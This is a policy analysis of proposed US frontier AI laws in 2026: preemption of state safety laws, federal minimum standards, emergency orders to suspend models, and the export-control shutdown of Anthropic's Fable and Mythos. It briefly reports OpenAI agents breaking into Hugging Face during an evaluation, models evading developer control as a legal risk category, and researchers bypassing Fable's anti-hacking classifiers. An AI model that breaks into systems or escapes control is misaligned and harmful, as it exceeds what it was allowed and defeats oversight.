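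The July bill is less clear about what happens when a developer rejects a verification organization's advice, a criticism Bullock made of the June draft. It penalizes a developer that fails to respond to the recommendations but does not plainly require the developer to carry them out. The under secretary could specify by rule when corrective action is mandatory. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order suspending the model.

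The thresholds for computing, revenue and spending could also become a problem, because the under secretary can raise them but not lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models that companies had built with less computing.

The bill does little to pay for the federal expertise that Bullock wants. It omits the June draft's $100 million a year for CAISI and provides only for fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The new under secretary could have few staff for a large amount of work.

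### Which state laws the two versions would displace

The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws about what happens once a model is in use.

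Everyone agrees that the draft would displace most of the three frontier safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office described them as "federalized" because the draft adopted many of their requirements. It also listed AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law that requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video.

Bullock thinks the clause would reach much further. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, in a way that a federal statute did not allow.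 Courts could strike down a state law about chatbots for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also displace Colorado's new AI law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions. Many states' child-safety rules for chatbots would be in doubt. The exception for "generally applicable" laws might not protect them, because courts have said little about what that term means for AI, as Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

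The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors intend this bar to cover SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and similar laws. The bill explicitly protects state laws on children's safety and on states' own purchases of AI.

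Most of the other laws on Bullock's list would probably survive. AB 2013 requires summaries of training data, but not for the purpose of assessing catastrophic risk. Watermarking and protections for employees who report dangers fall outside all three areas. California and Illinois could probably keep enforcing their whistleblower protections, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

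In the July wording, "new" could mean obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, which would leave existing laws in force. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise, but a court might not agree. The incident-reporting clause also refers to safety incidents involving "an AI model", not just a frontier model. The bill might therefore prevent a state from making a smaller developer report a serious incident, even though the bill would not require a report either.

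The July bill takes less power from the states than the June draft did, but the biggest change is that the preemption no longer expires. The June draft would have returned power to the states after three years unless Congress renewed the clause.

### Objections and the sponsors' reply

The most common objection is that a national standard would stop states from improving on it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws as the risks become harder to deny, and worries that a decent federal law written in 2026 could block them for years. Bullock therefore judged that the June draft would do more harm than good,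 despite containing the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

Many state legislators oppose preemption too, including some Republicans. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against a wide range of state measures. Fiefia, who signed the letter, still objects to a three-year term. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December conference. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit, so it is more open to this objection than the June draft. The Act would also bar the core of Fiefia's Utah bill, which he plans to bring back next year.

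NetChoice, a technology trade group, has the opposite complaint. It supported the June effort in general but called its auditing rules "aggressive" and feared that sharing data with auditors could expose trade secrets. The July bill lets developers impose security measures on auditors and remove sensitive details from published reports.

Trahan answered the critics in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said. She called preemption without such a standard a moratorium and said she would not support it. She wanted the federal government to regulate the development of frontier models while states kept authority over AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. She also cited the three-year limit, which would force Congress to check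 whether the law was working.

The July bill partly meets her own test. It matches the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois, and its licensed verification organizations go beyond anything in the three state laws. Its narrower preemption is close to Bullock's proposal to displace state rules on catastrophic risk only where Congress replaced them with federal ones. But the bill drops the time limit that Trahan used to reassure critics. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not strengthen them, and Congress would have no deadline for doing so.

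Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed one that could pass before the session ended. The bill did not pass before the election. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand.

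## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

Trahan's revision brought her closer to the critics of the June draft. Many House Democrats, state attorneys general, unions, consumer groups and AI safety organizations want Congress to regulate frontier developers without stopping the states from doing more.

The chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said in June that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already threatened to sue over Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had separately objected to federal moves. Brendan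 Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said that a national AI standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to a story carried by ArcaMax.

### Why they want states to stay free to act

The first argument is that states have strengthened their requirements with successive laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties. By September 2026, Illinois had enacted SB 315, which added outside audits. If Congress had made SB 53 a national ceiling in the fall of 2025, developers everywhere would now have 15 days to report a serious incident, and Illinois could not have required audits.

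California may soon go much further. This fall its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed putting every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators. Under his plan, the state could also order a model's shutdown in an emergency and cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, calls the plan much stronger than anything governments had proposed before. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so other states may follow.

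Supporters of a minimum also fear that a weak federal ceiling would last. The federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and stayed there for more than 15 years, while many states raised their own. If federal law had barred higher state minimums, workers in those states would have had to wait for Congress to raise the federal one. AI changes much faster than wages do, so an outdated limit could do more damage.

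The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July had no expiry date for its preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), noted that the bill would also preempt state laws immediately, while the private market for assessing developers "will take years to set up". According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill allows 180 days just to write the licensing rules for verification organizations. The gap may matter little for audits, because Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028. It matters more for safety plans, which California already requires and for which the federal minimum requirements could also take 180 days.

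*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that nothing in the July bill ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a trade group such as NetChoice persuaded a court that forcing companies to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, the court might strike down the federal disclosure rules but leave the ban on state ones in place. Neither level of government could then require disclosure under these laws. According to the essay, one added sentence would fix this. A federal minimum would largely avoid the problem, although the same free-speech argument could also defeat the state laws.

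Some safety groups do not reject preemption outright, but judge it by how much protection Congress would put in place before removing any. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, praised the July bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI has proposed a framework that accepts narrow, conditional preemption. Under it, the government would assess developers itself until a private market for assessments exists, and would keep the power to step in afterwards.

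### What the three state laws require

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are similar enough that a developer could use much of the same paperwork for all three. Each law uses the 10^26 threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When they release a new frontier model, all covered developers must publish a report describing its intended uses and restrictions.

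The Future of Privacy Forum compared the three laws before Illinois's governor had signed SB 315. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
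| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Ownership filings with the state | None | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general will enforce it, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' filings and can write more detailed rules.

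The three states' laws generally define a reportable incident as one that has caused actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might have no duty to tell any of the three states. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the developer to report the theft itself. Officials need to know about stolen weights before someone uses them, so a federal minimum would improve on even the strictest state laws in this respect.

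The lawmakers who wrote the three laws do not think disclosure is enough either. On September 4, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California Senator Scott Wiener, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech called for an independently verified agreement among the leading companies to pace development (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). In their letter, they wrote that such efforts are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). That is a good reason to let states strengthen their laws, but it also means that keeping the present laws in force would not, by itself, protect the public much.

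### The November revision of the FRONTIER Act

Trahan's summary of November 19 replaces the July bill's ban on state obligations with what it calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override only state laws that protect the public less than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, that deadline would override California's 15-day one, but Illinois could keep its audits and California could still pass Newsom's plan.

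The revision also provides for a new Office of AI Security, assigned evaluators and corrective orders, which could fix two weaknesses of the July bill. If the government assigned the evaluators, a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. An official who could issue corrective orders could also make a developer act on a reviewer's recommendations, which the July bill did not plainly require.

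Developers would also have to report more kinds of safety incidents and follow disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next models largely without people. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

As of November 29 Trahan had not released the full text, and much depends on how it defines "more protective". A judge comparing penalties, for example, could reasonably call either the July bill or New York's act stricter. The July bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, while New York allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. For a repeat violation that lasts one day, New York's maximum is three times as high. For one that lasts 30 days, the federal maximum would be $30 million, but the comparison depends on how New York's courts count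 a continuing violation, which the state's act leaves unclear.

The text also needs to specify whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and who compares them. The Commerce Department would decide faster than the courts, but an administration that dislikes state AI laws could use the power to declare them less protective. Having courts compare one provision at a time seems safer for those who want states to keep their authority, although developers might then wait years to learn which rules apply.

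### The SAFE AI Act

On the day Trahan published her summary, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released an outline of a second bill with a federal minimum, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. It would also add civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

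Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work and leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, which the White House opposed in February, would have made large developers publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, Broadband Breakfast reports. A federal minimum would remove the legal obstacle to a bill like that, but the White House could still lobby Utah's senators against it again.

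The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The House now has two proposals for a federal minimum, one with a Republican sponsor. But two days later, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Congress had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

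### Would developers face fifty regimes?

Technology companies object that a federal minimum would leave them with the same mixture of state laws they have now, plus a federal one. When Connecticut passed a broad AI law this year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the governor to veto it, warning that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment" (Broadband Breakfast). The association's president, Matt Schruers, says he wants a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

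This objection treats two different costs as one. Some compliance costs arise because states have different requirements. Others arise because the requirements are strict, and developers would pay those under any demanding law, including a federal one. Illinois's audit is probably the most expensive duty in the three state laws, but its cost comes mostly from strictness, because the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to hire an auditor every year.

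If a large developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, it can send the same report to all three states within 72 hours. It can also publish one safety framework on its website. The extra work is filing with several offices, keeping ownership records up to date in two states and having lawyers check the definitions. That is a nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but hardly a reason to avoid a state.

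The association's $600 billion estimate concerns the federal budget and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it does not measure these costs. The age checks Schruers cites are a real difficulty, but they come from online safety law. No difference between the three frontier laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison forces a developer to break one law to obey another.

That could change as more states legislate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that states disagree on key definitions and on scope. New York can write detailed rules that California and Illinois may not share. If two states set incompatible standards for an auditor's independence, a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same model.

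Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks Congress could prevent most of this by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to go further. At the December 1 conference that Keith covered, he said ordinary conflict preemption would then resolve any direct disagreement between state and federal law. But it would not resolve a clash between two states' laws if both are compatible with federal law. A company could argue that such laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but that argument is hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state.

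A federal minimum also does not answer the complaint that one large state can set policy for the whole country. If California capped the computing power that companies may use for automated AI research, a company based there could obey the cap without breaking any other state's law. But the cap could slow the development of models that people in all fifty states use, and voters outside California would have had no say in it. Supporters of a minimum can reply that Congress could still preempt a state rule that went too far. They would then be relying on Congress to act quickly, which they doubt it can do.

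Better evidence on cost and conflict should start to arrive in 2027. Developers will have been under SB 53 for a year when the RAISE Act takes effect, so they could publish how much the second law added to their costs. If it added only a few staff and some filing fees, the case for a ceiling would be much weaker. Enforcement will also provide evidence. Wiblin reports that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. If another state sued over the same events and sought a remedy that OpenAI could not reconcile with California's, the industry would have the documented conflict that its argument now lacks.

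## The case for a federal power to block a model's release

The federal minimum that Trahan and others propose would mostly require developers to publish, report and undergo audits. A developer could do all of this and still release a dangerous model, so some people want the government to be able to block the release.

In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies. The coalition's letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits and more testing before companies use new models, even internally. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

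Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on June 10 for a federal power to block a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says he did not do so earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and a law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He thinks Mythos's hacking abilities have now shown that the risks are real, and he thinks biological risks may soon follow.

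Amodei wants to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for those four risks. The law would also have to guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but Amodei's essay does not specify how.

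Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the CEO's proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Two days later, the government used export controls against Anthropic's models. Both supporters and critics of a new power now cite this.

Congress could require approval before release, let officials suspend a model they find dangerous, or create a duty of care that courts enforce. The most important difference is that if the government does nothing, a company cannot release its model under an approval rule but can under the other two options.

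### Approval before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that comes fairly close to an approval rule. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. The department oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

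Anyone developing a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, the developer would hand over the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the system, even as open source, and would owe at least $1 million a day.

However, the system would not have to pass the tests. The department would try to get around the system's safeguards, as a skilled attacker might, and give the developer a report on the risks. Even if the report showed that the system could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office promised "real transparency", which describes the bill more accurately than "licensing" would.

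The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on how often officials can ask for more material. The bill could also lead to licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

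Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that is closer to real approval. Independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell chaired the committee until 2025 and could do so again in January.

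Crowell & Moring report that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban the release of superintelligent systems outright. The firm says the bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If any one of those abilities were enough to meet the definition, the ban might cover models that companies already sell.

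### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, companies could release models without permission, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The section covers every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, which would be exempt from the bill's audits. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or last only until the company added a particular safeguard.

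The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the risk must be foreseeable and material, with potential harm above 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
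- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill then defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This seems to require that the risk exist now or soon, even if the disaster itself is not close. A model that could help someone engineer a pathogen might qualify before anyone had tried to misuse it. But a court might well give "imminent" its ordinary, stricter meaning, so the sponsors should say which they intend.

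The finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons. If the department has published relevant testing methods, it must apply them and include the results. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can act without that official's agreement.

In an emergency, the secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The company normally gets notice beforehand and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the risk is too urgent to wait, but must then promptly give the company a chance to fix the problem.

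If the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and the secretary uses all the time the bill allows, the process would run like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 10 | The company asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary decides, after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
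| 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A final order requires the full written finding. The secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must lift an order once the company meets the order's stated conditions or the danger has passed.

At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That is a fairly light burden, and the secretary chooses the hearing officer.

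The company cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, except by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapses, no judge will review the evidence for it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan mentions judicial review in its summary of the section but not this limit.

The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and under that standard courts usually defer to an agency on technical evidence.

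A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly changing the model and releasing it under another name.

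Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency used another law for that purpose, its action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. The AI Kill Switch Act would conflict with this limit because it would give the Department of Homeland Security its own shutdown power. If Congress passed both bills, the second would probably have to mention section 8 expressly for the department's power to survive.

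However, the clause does not cover restrictions that officials impose for other reasons. An official might avoid it by citing a lesser security concern or the ordinary purposes of export controls. The clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the grounds, so a judge could look beyond the stated reason, but the company would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the actual grounds.

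### A duty of care enforced in court

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

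The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how strong the power to block would be. Part of their plan would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

With a duty of care, Congress does not have to predict every danger. As developers learn about new risks, courts can expect them to take new precautions. But Reuters could not establish what the senators meant by "reasonable". A company might not learn that its precautions were inadequate until a judge said so, perhaps after a disaster. The threat of damages also has less effect when a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. The secretary's power to demand proof in advance would therefore be important to this design.

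*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz cancelled a markup before the August recess and said in September that his committee might hold one. Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, and the talks seem to have produced no text or markup since.

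The reports also left unclear whether the government or the company would have to go to court first. Under section 8, the model is unavailable while the company contests the order. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill that would reverse this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act under the bill, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Presumably the company could keep offering the model until the judge ruled.

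The judge could halt a model only to prevent foreseeable, near-term harm on the scale that section 8 requires. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated AI research, one of the four risks Amodei listed in June, would not count by itself.

An aircraft manufacturer must show the FAA that a new design is safe before selling it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would instead have to show that a model was about to become catastrophically dangerous. Outside evaluators would test models, but a poor result would not be enough to stop a release.

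### A dedicated review agency

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that would combine routine review with emergency powers. Martijn Rasser is a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national-security think tank. He thinks Congress needs to create a credible evaluator, because without one officials would have little evidence on which to base their orders. He thinks Congress also needs to give the government legal authority to act on the evaluator's findings, so that officials no longer have to use laws written for other purposes.

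The agency would build on CAISI and review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If a serious threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it and could then issue a temporary order. An independent party would have to confirm the problem, and the agency would have to publish or serve a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

Rasser also wants remedies to match the danger. If users found a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the agency could require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to criminals, the company might have to limit access and keep better logs. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Section 8 also allows partial restrictions, but only after the secretary determines there is an imminent catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover the less serious cases.

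Rasser acknowledges that 72 hours is very little time to evaluate a frontier model, but says the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from its pre-release review. His two powers therefore depend on each other, since an agency without routine access to models would probably struggle to meet the deadline.

### Political misuse and capture

Any official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company or help its rivals. Section 8 offers some protection by requiring reasons and notice to Congress. But the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and the secretary appoints the under secretary who is supposed to provide expert advice. By Rasser's count, the June shutdown lasted 18 days. A similar one could start and end under section 8 without any judge considering the evidence, and the secretary would not have to publish any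 order except a final one.

Anthropic's draft protects companies much better against misuse of the blocking power, but it makes the government slower to act. A compromise would let the secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge to approve the order within a few days. Courts already do something similar when they grant a temporary restraining order in an emergency and hold a fuller hearing soon afterwards.

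Rasser proposes giving the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms so that a president could not easily replace them, but those terms may not protect them. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield the single head of a powerful regulator from dismissal, and Trump has since fired members of multi-member commissions too.

Officials could also fail to use the power when they should. Under Section 8, the secretary "may" issue an order, so even a verification organization's warning of imminent catastrophe would not oblige the secretary to act. With a commerce secretary who is skeptical of AI safety concerns, inaction seems at least as likely as misuse. An approval rule handles this risk better, because a model stays unreleased until somebody takes responsibility for releasing it.

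A related worry is that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of this. Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt most startups, but a challenger that had just crossed the threshold would face the same tests as companies with years of practice and large compliance teams.

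Rasser responds that the present system is already captured. Amazon's researchers reportedly found the weakness that led to the June order, and the company's chief executive took it privately to the treasury secretary. Rasser concludes that an agency would carry "strictly less" risk of capture. This is too confident, because the government intervened against one company in June, whereas the new agency would review every frontier release. If captured, it could favor its friends much more often. One cautionary example is the FAA, which let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

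His detailed proposals are more persuasive than the general claim. Under them, Congress would fund the agency so that it didn't rely on industry fees, several evaluators would compete, and officials would have to wait before taking jobs with the companies they had reviewed.

### Delay and models out of reach

Many opponents of licensing expect it to be slow and rigid. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a libertarian commentary on Cantwell's framework, prefers standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology because they are usually voluntary and often revised. But the least careful developer could ignore voluntary standards, as it can under the White House's present approach.

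Rasser replies that the 30-day review could run alongside the tests companies already run before release, so it would add little time. A company can also plan for a scheduled review more easily than for a sudden shutdown, which disrupts customers who have built the model into their work. This is a good argument for early review, provided the agency has enough staff. CAISI has about 30 people, and Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year. Congress would also have to say whether a company could release its model if the agency missed the deadline.

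But a review before release would not catch every danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a rule about release would not have prevented the break-in. The Risk Evaluation Act restricts only release outside the company. Section 8 has the considerable advantage of also covering development and internal use, but officials would have to find out about a danger before they could act under it.

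Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado concludes that any evaluation of such models should come before publication. Section 8 could stop a developer from publishing weights. After publication, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them, so anyone else who already had a copy could keep using it.

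Foreign models are even harder to block. The Commerce Department could order a Chinese company to stop offering a model to Americans, but it could not realistically stop the company from publishing the weights in China. Maldonado therefore wants officials to show, before restricting an American model, that open or foreign models do not already have the same dangerous ability. Otherwise users may switch to models that no American authority can patch or monitor.

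This is a sensible test, but officials should apply it to how well each model performs a task, not just whether it can do it. A weaker model might find one serious software flaw in a month while a new one finds hundreds. Delaying the new model would then give defenders time to fix the flaws, even if foreign developers caught up later. The benefit would depend on how far behind those developers were and whether defenders used the time.

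## Can the Commerce Department already stop a release through export controls?

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, and no court ruled on it. Export controls also restrict only what foreigners receive, so they cannot by themselves stop a company from selling a model to Americans. If the department can still bring about such shutdowns at will, Congress has less need to create a blocking power and more need to limit the existing one.

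### The Fable episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense.

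Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a license before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

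The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened before the letter arrived. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a bypass serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the same report, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, and they believed the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

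Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could do too.

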